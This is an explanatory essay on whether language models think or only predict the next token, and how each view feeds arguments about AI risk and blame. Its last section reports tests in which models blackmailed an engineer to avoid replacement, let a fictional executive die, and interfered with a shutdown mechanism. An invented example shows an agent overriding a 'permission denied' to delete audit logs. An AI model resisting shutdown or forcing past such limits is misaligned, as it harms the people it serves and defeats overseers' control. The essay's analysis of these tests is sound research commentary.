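# How claims that machines think, or only predict, are used in arguments about AI risk and responsibility

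## What do people mean when they say that a machine thinks or only predicts?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their output (answers, essays, working software) looks much like the work of someone thinking. Philosophers have long disputed whether anything in a machine counts as thinking. The question now matters in practice because people base arguments about risk and blame on their answers to it. Some argue that AI is dangerous because it reasons and wants things, while others argue that it is harmless because it only predicts words. People also use both descriptions of AI when they argue about who is responsible for damage a system has done. A *mental attribution* is a claim that a system has a mental state or capacity, such as a belief, a goal, understanding or a feeling.

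People say of the same system that "it only predicts the next word" and that "it worked out a plan". The two remarks sound contradictory, and the press has treated them that way. Time, in *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, contrasted a finding that Claude plans ahead with the conventional wisdom that such models are fancy autocomplete. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported the finding in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".

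Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a model writing a rhyming couplet had internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and pick a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted the activity for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

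Both remarks are true of that couplet. "Predicts" describes the form of the output, which the model produced one piece at a time by assigning probabilities to what might come next. "Plan" describes part of the cause, since an internal state representing a word at the end of the line helped determine those probabilities.

### How developers make a system, and which part of it "predicts"

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's software, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). In *pre-training*, the model receives a stretch of text from an enormous collection and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. An algorithm then compares these probabilities with the token that did follow, and adjusts the model's weights, which are its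 internal numbers, to make that token more probable next time.

The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose "The cat is on the" is followed by "mat". The penalty is about 2.3 if the model gave "mat" a 10% chance, and about 0.7 if it gave it 50%. Training starts with random weights, so the first guesses are no better than chance, and it continues for billions of steps. This process is *next-token prediction* in the strict sense. Millière and Buckner point out that nothing in it favours text that is true, useful or inoffensive.

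So developers train the model further on worked examples of good responses, which is still next-token prediction but on better-chosen text. Then people rank several responses to the same request, a second model learns to score responses the way those people ranked them, and the developers adjust the language model's weights so that it produces responses with high scores. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

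Another kind of reinforcement learning uses automatic checks instead of raters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes how developers reward a model for results such as a correct answer in mathematics or a working program. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and the report attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to these "reasoning" systems.

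The last step involves no training at all. Developers put the model inside ordinary software that treats some of its outputs as instructions: search for this, run that program, change this file. The software carries out the instruction, adds the result to the text that the model receives, and calls the model again. A model that runs in such a loop is an *agent*. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives an example from genetics. GeneGPT, a language model with access to biological databases, scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin's comment is that the predictor stays the same and the system does not. (The comparison is a little looser than that, since the unaided scores come from a range of models.)

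As a description of what training aims at, "it only predicts" fits pre-training exactly and training on worked examples well enough, but it does not fit reinforcement learning. When a model is rewarded for writing a program that works, it does not have to match the next token of any existing text. The training raises the probability of whatever strings of tokens led to success.

"Predicts" accurately describes what a model does at every stage when it runs. Each call to the model, whether in a chat window or hundreds of steps into an agent's job, returns probabilities for the next token, and software picks a token using them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a language model as "a machine that predicts the next token" and does not use the phrase dismissively.

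The problem with saying that a machine "only predicts" is the word "only". *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) accepts that LLMs predict the next token but rejects the "just", in part because anyone who wanted a more reductive account could go one level lower and say that the model merely crunches numbers. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding from a low-level description alone that a system lacks a capacity.

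### Four things "thinks" can mean

"Thinks" is the vaguer of the two words, and the British mathematician Alan Turing considered it too vague to argue over. In 1950 he proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that machines would one day play it so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) interpret Turing as calling for equal standards, under which nobody should deny that a thing thinks simply because it is a machine.

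In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle used a thought experiment called the Chinese room to argue that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, however good the conversation. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to match incoming characters with characters to send out. The replies make perfect sense to a Chinese speaker, but the person understands none of them. Critics answered that the understanding might belong to the whole room rather than to the person inside.

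Turing asked about behaviour, while Searle asked about something that behaviour doesn't settle. People who say today that an AI system thinks may mean either, or something in between, so it helps to separate four meanings.

In the least demanding sense, a machine thinks if it performs a task that takes a person some thought. The test is to give it the task and check the result. Claude can add 36 and 59 to get 95, and so can a pocket calculator. Nobody supposes that the calculator has a goal, since it doesn't look for another way to reach the sum if its 9 key sticks.

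*Goal-directed behaviour* must change its means when something blocks them and still reach the same outcome. If the wire between a thermostat and the boiler is cut, the thermostat goes on closing the same switch. An animal, by contrast, "seeks food in many different ways", as *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* puts it. A fair test for an AI agent is to ask it for a working program, take away a piece of software it was relying on, and see whether it writes a substitute.

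*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has agency to the extent that it adapts robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A chess program may adapt well in chess but nowhere else. A language model can change its answer because of an irrelevant detail in the request, which is a kind of flexibility but serves no goal.

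Flexible behaviour does not show what produces it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, whose programmers had written out in advance a good reply to anything anyone might type. It would converse like an adult by looking up each reply. A big enough table could also hold an entry for every obstacle to a goal, and the machine would get round them all with no internal state that represented the goal. No one could build such a table, but the example shows that claiming a system behaves flexibly is different from claiming that *internal states that work like beliefs and plans* produce the behaviour.

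To test whether a model has beliefs, researchers have to examine and change its internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". When they replaced the internal activity for Texas with the activity for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model had not simply memorised the reply. Its answer depended on an internal representation of Texas, which counts as a belief in a thin, functional sense.

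The couplet is the corresponding example for planning, but it is less clear how widely that finding applies. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also looked for planning in Qwen-3, a family of models that anyone can download and inspect. They counted an internal state as a plan only if it caused the model both to produce a particular later word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Their simplest case is a sentence that begins "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". The smallest models always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion parameters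 (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) usually got "an" right, and did worse when the researchers switched off the activity for "accountant". In couplets, though, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

Other groups disagree about how small a model can be and still plan a rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of such planning in 23 open models, from 1 billion parameters up. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that the coming rhyme could be read from a model's internal activity at the line break, more clearly in larger models. But reading a word from that activity is weaker evidence of planning than changing the word there. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6. An observer could predict its later outputs from its internal activity even though the model plans nothing.

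Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to change the rhyme in four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin replaced the whole internal state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin interprets the result as a limit on where the effect occurs, not as a refutation. The evidence for planning one word ahead looks solid in some models, and this planning seems to increase with model size. The evidence for planning across a whole line comes mainly from one Anthropic model. None of these studies covers the strongest systems of 2026.

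*Consciousness* is the most demanding meaning. A system is conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that system. Swapping Texas for California gives no evidence about this, because the result is the same whether or not the model feels anything. A functional description, which explains what the internal states cause, can also be complete without mentioning experience.

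A chatbot may write that it is in pain. The same report from a person would be good evidence of pain, but developers train these models on human writing, which is full of such reports, and Grzankowski and colleagues think that this plausibly explains the chatbot's sentence completely. Models also describe their own workings unreliably. Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit, but when asked how it did the sum, Claude describes carrying the one. This doesn't prove that the system has no experience, but the system's own reports can't settle whether it does.

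### Inflationism, deflationism and the intentional stance

Grzankowski and colleagues use *inflationism* for the view that at least some mental attributions to language models are accurate, and *deflationism* for the view that none are. Someone who thinks a model has a single belief about the capital of Texas, but no experience at all, is therefore an inflationist. Grzankowski and colleagues hold a modest form of inflationism. They accept ordinary talk of what a model knows, believes or wants unless there is some special reason against it, because they think such states need not involve anything metaphysically grand, but they want much more caution about consciousness.

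Lin credits current models with "functional understanding", the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have unified beliefs, intentions or consciousness. This makes Lin an inflationist if functional understanding counts as mental and a deflationist if it doesn't, and no experiment on a model would decide whether it does. Much of the disagreement between the camps likewise seems to be about what it takes for anyone at all to have a belief.

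In *True Believers*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett describes two views of what it is to have a belief. The first likens it to having a virus, a fact about a person's insides that an observer can guess at well or badly. The second likens it to having style or talent, which depends partly on an observer's interpretation. Dennett built an influential account of belief on the usefulness of such interpretation for prediction.

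People predict the weather from the laws of physics, which Dennett calls the *physical stance*. They usually predict a computer from what its makers designed it to do, which is the *design stance*. Both examples appear in *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books. The *intentional stance* is to predict a thing by treating it as a rational agent. People work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then expect it to act in whatever way would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett's standard case is a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from its circuits or code, but a decent player can often predict it well by assuming that it wants to win and can see the board.

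The obvious objection is that this makes belief too easy to attribute. The stance works even on a thermostat, which "wants" the room at 65 degrees and "thinks" that closing the switch will get it there. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that a mental description is useful when it unites behaviour that no single mechanical explanation would cover. This test admits the animal that gets food in many ways but excludes the thermostat, which has only one switch. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) takes up a related worry, that Dennett makes agency depend on the observer. List would ask instead whether there are good explanatory reasons to regard a system as an agent.

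The two pictures of belief call for different evidence in the case of the carrot couplet. A reader who assumed that Claude "wanted" a rhyme would have predicted the end of the line fairly well without examining the model's internals. Lindsey and colleagues looked for an internal state behind the rhyme and found one that they could suppress. Someone who says that the machine worked out a plan could mean either that this assumption predicts its behaviour or that it has such a state, and the first claim would survive even if the laboratory's finding turned out to be wrong. Ward adopts the intentional stance for much this reason, to describe behaviour precisely while leaving open whether the system really has mental states. The stance also leaves open whether the system has experiences. A player who expects a chess program to guard its queen because it "wants" to win will usually be right, without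 having claimed anything about what the program feels.

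## Does "it only predicts the next word" show that a system is harmless?

People who dismiss warnings about AI often start from how language models work. Written out in full, their argument runs as follows:

1. A language model only predicts the next token.
2. Whatever only predicts cannot understand or want anything.
3. Whatever cannot understand or want anything cannot be dangerous.
4. So a language model cannot be dangerous.

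The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. People seldom state the whole argument. In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all" and that they produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word comes next. The journalist Kelsey Piper quotes both remarks in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). Piper complains that Harper was still promoting the Atlantic article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment, and adds that the claim about prediction, if true, would also justify dismissing people who fear that AIs might act against human interests. But nothing Piper quotes from Harper mentions danger, so a reader who concludes that AI is harmless has to supply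 the third premise themselves.

One of Piper's readers replied by stating the first premise without qualification: "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors." This is true of a model while it runs, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the other two premises.

### From "it predicts" to "it cannot understand"

Millière and Buckner explain their Redescription Fallacy with a piano. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it would be silly to conclude that pianos cannot produce harmony. Similarly, a brain is a collection of neurons firing. Both descriptions are true, but they leave out how the parts work together, and what a piano or a brain can do depends on that.

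A critic can repair the argument by showing that the system's mechanism prevents it from doing the thing in question. This works for a piano, which cannot make a held note grow louder because nothing adds energy to the string after the hammer strikes it. Saying that a model predicts the next token doesn't identify any such obstacle to understanding. But the argument's failure doesn't show that a model understands anything. Millière and Buckner start from the hypothesis that a model merely retrieves stored text, like Ned Block's imaginary machine, and then look for evidence that would refute it.

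Grzankowski and colleagues examine arguments that try to explain away signs of a mind by pointing to how a model came about or how it works. Some of these arguments treat mental explanations as unnecessary. For example, when a model writes that Paris is the capital of France, the critic says that successful prediction explains the sentence, so we don't need to suppose that the model believes it.

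The argument that a system only predicts the next word, and so does not reason, works only if the two explanations compete, and often they don't. A full account of the nerves and muscles involved in reaching for a glass of water does not usually lead anyone to deny that the person was thirsty. Someone who reasons differently about language models has to explain what makes them different. Nor does training a system to predict text rule out reasoning. Predicting text covers an enormous range of tasks, and reasoning would help with many of them. For example, predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is an exercise in logic.

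The deflationist's explanation also has to be better than one that appeals to beliefs. It is simpler, but Grzankowski and colleagues object that it is uninformative, because "it predicted the next token" fits whatever a model writes, right or wrong. "This model can work out what other people falsely believe" is easier to prove wrong, since it implies that the model will pass other tests of the same ability. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of patterns in language models' writing, makes a similar point about its own results. All three of its models predict tokens, so that fact does not explain why they behaved differently from one another. The deflationist's explanation is more convincing for a chatbot's reports of pain.

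Others argue that a model's training makes understanding impossible. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that a language model's text is not grounded in any intent to communicate, any model of the world or any model of the reader's state of mind. They said it could not be, "because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might come to represent people's intentions while learning to predict what they write. This is especially plausible once developers train it on estimates of what people prefer. Whether a model does so depends on its internal workings, and the experiment that swapped Texas for California is evidence against the claim that no model represents anything about the world.

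That reply shifts the burden of proof, but it does not show that models understand. Bender and colleagues also argue that language pairs form with meaning and that training text supplies only the form. Someone who thinks understanding words requires contact with the things they refer to can accept every laboratory finding and still deny that a chatbot understands. But their argument then relies on a theory of understanding, and the fact that models predict tokens adds little to it.

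### Two attacks on "only", and the best replies

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander argues that the dismissal "it only predicts the next word" confuses levels. Evolution favoured whatever helped people to survive and reproduce. The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to a theory called predictive coding, they learn largely by predicting what the senses will deliver next and correcting their errors. Knowing that tigers pounce helps a person who meets one to predict what will happen, so this process builds up knowledge of tigers.

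What training rewarded tells us little about what goes on inside a trained system as it works on a problem. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution, and next-token prediction to predictive coding, in which the brain learns by predicting its input. Although both processes shaped the human brain, a person doing a sum is carrying the one, not thinking about reproduction or predicting a teacher's next word. Alexander also cites a study by Anthropic of how Claude decides where to break a line of text, which is clearly a next-token task. Unlike a table of which token tends to follow which, the model tracked its position along the line as a point on a helix-like curve in six dimensions, and compared quantities by rotating such curves.

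A deflationist should answer that the comparison undermines the inference from "it only predicts" to "it cannot understand", but doesn't show that predictors do understand. A program that forecasts rain may also have learned by correcting its predictions, and nobody thinks it understands weather. The helix shows that the model's calculation is elaborate, not that the model comprehends anything. Brains and models also differ at the level where Alexander sees a parallel. A brain predicts its own sensations, and a bad guess about a tiger may lead to serious injury, whereas a model in pre-training predicts text that other people wrote, and an error only leads to an adjustment of its weights. Alexander calls the analogy close but not exact, and allows that some of the differences might matter. Still, the premise under attack is that *whatever* only predicts cannot understand, and that premise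 is false if predictive coding is even roughly right, because people are then predictors in the relevant sense.

Piper objects that "it only predicts the next word" leaves out later training. Piper installed GPT-2, an old model with no training beyond text prediction, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued, "and the first president ever to resign under fire". Today's products answer the question because of their later training. They can also write deliberately surprising text on request, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can only produce the most likely words.

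Piper's statement that almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes from later training looks too strong. The reader who objected had a good reply to most of Piper's argument. Later training shifts the predictions, but the model still makes predictions, and it had most of its information beforehand. The surprising text is the likely continuation once someone has asked for it. Piper also admits that GPT-2 is a weak example. Bender and colleagues reproduce output from GPT-3, its much larger successor. Two researchers gave GPT-3 a few questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group, and it continued in the same format with fluent answers of its own. Millière and Buckner describe how a few English sentences paired with their French translations can be enough for a model to translate the next sentence.

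But the reply doesn't help the dismissive argument, because if a pure predictor already had the abilities, then prediction doesn't rule them out. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, whom *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* quotes as a proponent of the label, took this view in 2024. He found it noteworthy that next-token prediction "is sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems".

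Piper also points to what the systems do. While Piper was writing the article, Claude was modifying a video game's code in another window. When the game crashed, Piper mentioned that a screenshot of the error was on the desktop, and Claude found it, read the message and fixed the fault. Piper recommends predicting Claude's behaviour by asking what a very smart, very motivated person would do, which is close to Dennett's intentional stance. The objecting reader had asked a Claude model to add a major feature to a program and thought that the time spent hunting its bugs cancelled out the gain. Two anecdotes can't establish how reliable the models are, but both describe a model that was changing files, which the dismissive argument does not address.

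### When the next prediction is a command

Lin points out that inside a loop with tools, next-token prediction can implement a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given everything the system has received so far. In an invented example, someone asks an agent to free up space on a company's server so that the nightly backup can run. For simplicity, the example treats each command as a single choice, although a command's probability is really the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

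1. The software sends the request to the model. The model gives 80% to a command that lists the largest folders and 20% to everything else. The software picks the listing and runs it.
2. The result comes back as text: a folder of old logs fills half the disk. The software adds this to the input and calls the model again. Deleting the logs now gets 70%. The software runs the deletion, and the server answers "permission denied".
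3. That refusal is now part of the input too. The model gives 60% to telling the user about the problem, 30% to a command that changes the permissions on the folder, and 10% to everything else. The software draws at random in these proportions, and this time it draws the change of permissions.
4. Deleting the logs now gets 90%, and the deletion succeeds. The backup runs. The logs were the company's only record of who had opened its customers' files.

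Every percentage in this story is a prediction, and the model did nothing except produce them. But the logs are gone. The probability of the whole run is a product of two kinds of factor:

P(run) = p(command 1 | input 1) × q(result 1 | command 1) × p(command 2 | input 2) × q(result 2 | command 2) × …

The model supplies the *p* terms and the server supplies the *q* terms. The server could have refused the change of permissions but allowed it. "It only predicts" is true of each *p*, but we can't infer anything from it about the product of the *p* and *q* terms. If the software had shown each command to a person and waited for approval, the same model with the same probabilities might have deleted nothing.

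The risk also depends on how many steps a system takes. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of issuing a destructive command at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one such command is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real steps are not independent, and a good agent may notice a mistake and undo it, so the true figure could be much lower or higher, and we can't tell which from a description of a single step.

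The setup around a model affects its usefulness in the same way. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher at diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a follow-up, the doctor and the model each assessed the case independently before the model combined their assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

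The agent on the server got round an obstacle to delete the logs. That is the mark of goal-directed behaviour, although a single run is weak evidence that the agent wanted to delete them. Putting a model in a loop does not guarantee such behaviour, so someone has to run the loop to find out what it does. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) describes a test in which two instances of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In most trials the pair made only legal moves but shuffled disks back and forth without ever finishing.

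### Does prediction put a ceiling on what systems can do?

A more careful sceptic can drop the claim about minds and argue that predicting the next word limits what a system can do. If the limit is low enough, the system cannot pose some dangers, whether or not it understands anything. An experiment could refute this argument, unlike the dismissive one.

One version of the argument is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each token right with probability *p* and cannot correct itself, it gets *T* tokens right in a row with probability *pᵀ*. An answer of 10,000 tokens then has about a 37% chance of being flawless at 99.99% accuracy per token, and less than a 0.005% chance at 99.9%. The weak point is the assumption that the model never corrects a mistake.

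Another version of the argument concerns planning. Critics tend to conflate training a model to predict each token when it always sees the correct text so far with letting a finished model write token by token from its own output. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) separates the two and traces some planning failures to the training. It also cites work suggesting that some otherwise unlearnable problems become learnable when the training text includes the intermediate steps, so the limit depends on what developers train a model to predict.

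The best-known test came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) used four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. Three involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with a rival's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. The fourth, the Tower of Hanoi, takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with *n* disks, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

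They tested reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain difficulty. Models without the extra reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles and worse on medium ones, and both kinds failed on the hard ones. Near the point where they began to fail, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, though they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on five disks but failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes only 11 moves. The researchers suspect that the web has fewer examples of the river puzzle, which would mean that familiarity mattered as well as difficulty.

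Newspapers covered Apple's study, and some critics took it as proof that reasoning models are just parrots. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, found a serious mistake in it. Apple's researchers had scored models as failing the river puzzle with six or more pairs, which has no solution when the boat holds three. Lawsen also argued that the models ran into length limits. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 15 disks takes some 330,000 tokens, and Apple's team allowed only 64,000. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models handled 15 disks with very high accuracy, though Lawsen concedes that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

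Length can't fully explain the failures, because the models were already failing at eight disks, where the moves need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen answers that the models stop early because they misjudge their own limits, and one model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues reply in their revised version that with eight disks the first illegal move typically comes around move 40, which is a mistake in the solution rather than a choice to cut it short. They also dropped the largest versions of both disputed puzzles, and noted that their models had mostly failed the river puzzle from three pairs onwards.

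Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so that length was no longer an obstacle, and it still broke down at around eight disks. On river puzzles that have a solution, it did well even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did much worse with four or five pairs and a boat for three, but had little trouble with the small boats that the models Apple tested had failed on. So the Tower of Hanoi failure was real, but the river puzzle failure had more to do with the particular models and the test than with prediction.

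Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the "robustness strategy", which treats a system's failures as evidence that it lacks an ability. A pupil who passes one teacher's arithmetic tests and fails everyone else's probably hasn't learned arithmetic, and the same reasoning can fairly lower our confidence in a model. But failures can have other causes. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive text as tokens rather than letters. People make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though it was Noah's Ark. Writing out 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without an error tests careful bookkeeping as well as a grasp of the puzzle. Writing a program that solves the 15-disk version doesn't prove such a grasp either, since the solution is a textbook example that a model may have memorised.

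Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools because they wanted to test reasoning. That restriction is reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't suit an assessment of risk, because an agent that can write and run a program will move the disks even if it couldn't list the moves unaided.

Results in mathematics have refuted the stronger claim that systems built on prediction can only rearrange what people have already worked out. Lin describes AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes solutions and a separate program scores them. Applied to 67 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on several. Results in 2026 went much further. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified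 the proof. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao said that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

Sceptics may well be right that pre-training alone would not have produced these results, and that models make clerical errors in long lists of moves. Neither point gives much reassurance about a system with further training and tools.

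### "It understands nothing" as a warning

Bender and colleagues deny as firmly as Harper does that language models understand anything, but they draw the opposite practical conclusion. They coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches together bits of language according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". In 2021, when GPT-3 was among the largest models, they thought such models were dangerous partly because nobody means what the text says. People can't help reading fluent text as though someone meant it, so they may trust it or act on it.

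The most concrete example of harm in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" involves machine translation. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, the software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The software had no desires and, by the paper's account, did not understand the text. The paper also describes models that repeat the prejudices in their training text, and warns that extremists could use GPT-3, which can write as a conspiracy theorist, to fill a message board and make recruits feel that they were among like-minded people.

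Like landslides, these cases show that something can be dangerous without being able to understand or want anything. A defender might reply that a system that cannot want anything cannot *set out* to harm anyone. That is plausible, perhaps even true by definition, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that language models do no harm on purpose. It does not rule out harm from accidents or misuse.

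People now use the phrase "stochastic parrot" differently from the paper. Lin complains that treating models as mere parrots *understates* the risks of unreliability, scale and misuse, which are close to the risks that Bender and colleagues were trying to publicise. The essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the phrase never stood for a single argument, so people go on using it after others have refuted a particular claim. For instance, evidence that models represent facts about the world would not refute the point about prejudiced training text.

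The paper's other theme was responsibility. Bender and colleagues worried that synthetic text can enter a conversation with no person or organisation accountable for it. Four of them returned to the subject in March 2023, when they objected to an open letter that cited their work and called for a pause in AI development. The letter was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these recommendations.

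*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. It holds the builders of these systems accountable, not the systems themselves, and objects to human-like descriptions partly because they obscure that responsibility. A tribunal similarly held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer.

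DAIR later wrote, in *stochastic parrots day*, that many of the harms the paper warned about had occurred. Its examples are exploited workers who filter hateful content and an engineer who claimed that chatbots are sentient. Both concern people, and neither shows whether a more capable agent might cause the kind of harm the open letter warned about. The case for holding builders responsible doesn't depend on whether an agent might cause such harm, or on denying that machines have minds. A dog's owner may have to pay when it bites someone, even though the dog has wants of its own.

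## Does saying that a system "schemes" or "wants" show that it is dangerous?

Some people who worry about AI also rest their case on a claim about minds. They begin with something a system did, usually in a test, and reason like this:

1. The system did what a scheming person would do in its place.
2. So it has a schemer's motives.
3. So it will act on those motives in other situations.
4. So it is dangerous.

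In AI research, *scheming* means covertly pursuing an unintended goal while appearing to comply. The argument that a scheming system is dangerous depends mostly on inferring a motive from one piece of behaviour, and "motive" can mean two things. It can mean whatever state of the system led to this one action. The system certainly had a motive in that sense, but a state that arose from one strange prompt may never arise again, so it doesn't follow that the system is dangerous. "Motive" can also mean a standing tendency that the system carries from one situation to the next, like jealousy in a person. The danger would then follow easily, but one episode is weak evidence that the system has such a tendency.

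When a person blackmails a colleague, we infer that they may do similar things in other situations, and we are often right because a person's character doesn't change much from day to day. A language model can write as a patient tutor in one conversation and as a pirate in the next, so we have to test whether its behavior in one situation carries over to others.

### The blackmail and shutdown tests

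In May 2025 Anthropic published a safety report on Claude Opus 4, then its newest model. In one test, researchers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's email, where it read that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers encouraged it to consider the long-term consequences of its responses and left it two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. In most runs the model threatened to expose the affair. Nolan (2025), describing the result in Fortune, wrote of engineers "who it believed were planning to shut it down".

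A month later Anthropic reported tests of this kind on 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Nolan calls DeepSeek-R1's rate the lowest, but *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* (Particle.news) lists far lower rates from adapted versions of the test, with 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9% for OpenAI's o3 and 1% for its o4-mini.

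In a more extreme scenario, most of the models took actions that led to a fictional executive's death. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived". It also said that its experiments had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas real work usually leaves other options, such as raising the problem with someone. Elsewhere the researchers wrote more boldly that the models "didn't stumble into misaligned behavior accidentally; they calculated it as the optimal path". (*Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of outcomes that its developers or users did not intend.)

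Some headlines left out the caveats, such as FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*. Çelebi (2025), in *Anthropic finds*, wrote that "96% of top AI models" had chosen blackmail over shutdown, but the figure was a share of runs for two models, not of all models.

Palisade Research gave models a simple task in a setting that contained a shutdown mechanism. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism and finished the task. The headline of Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* suggested that the models might be developing a "survival drive".

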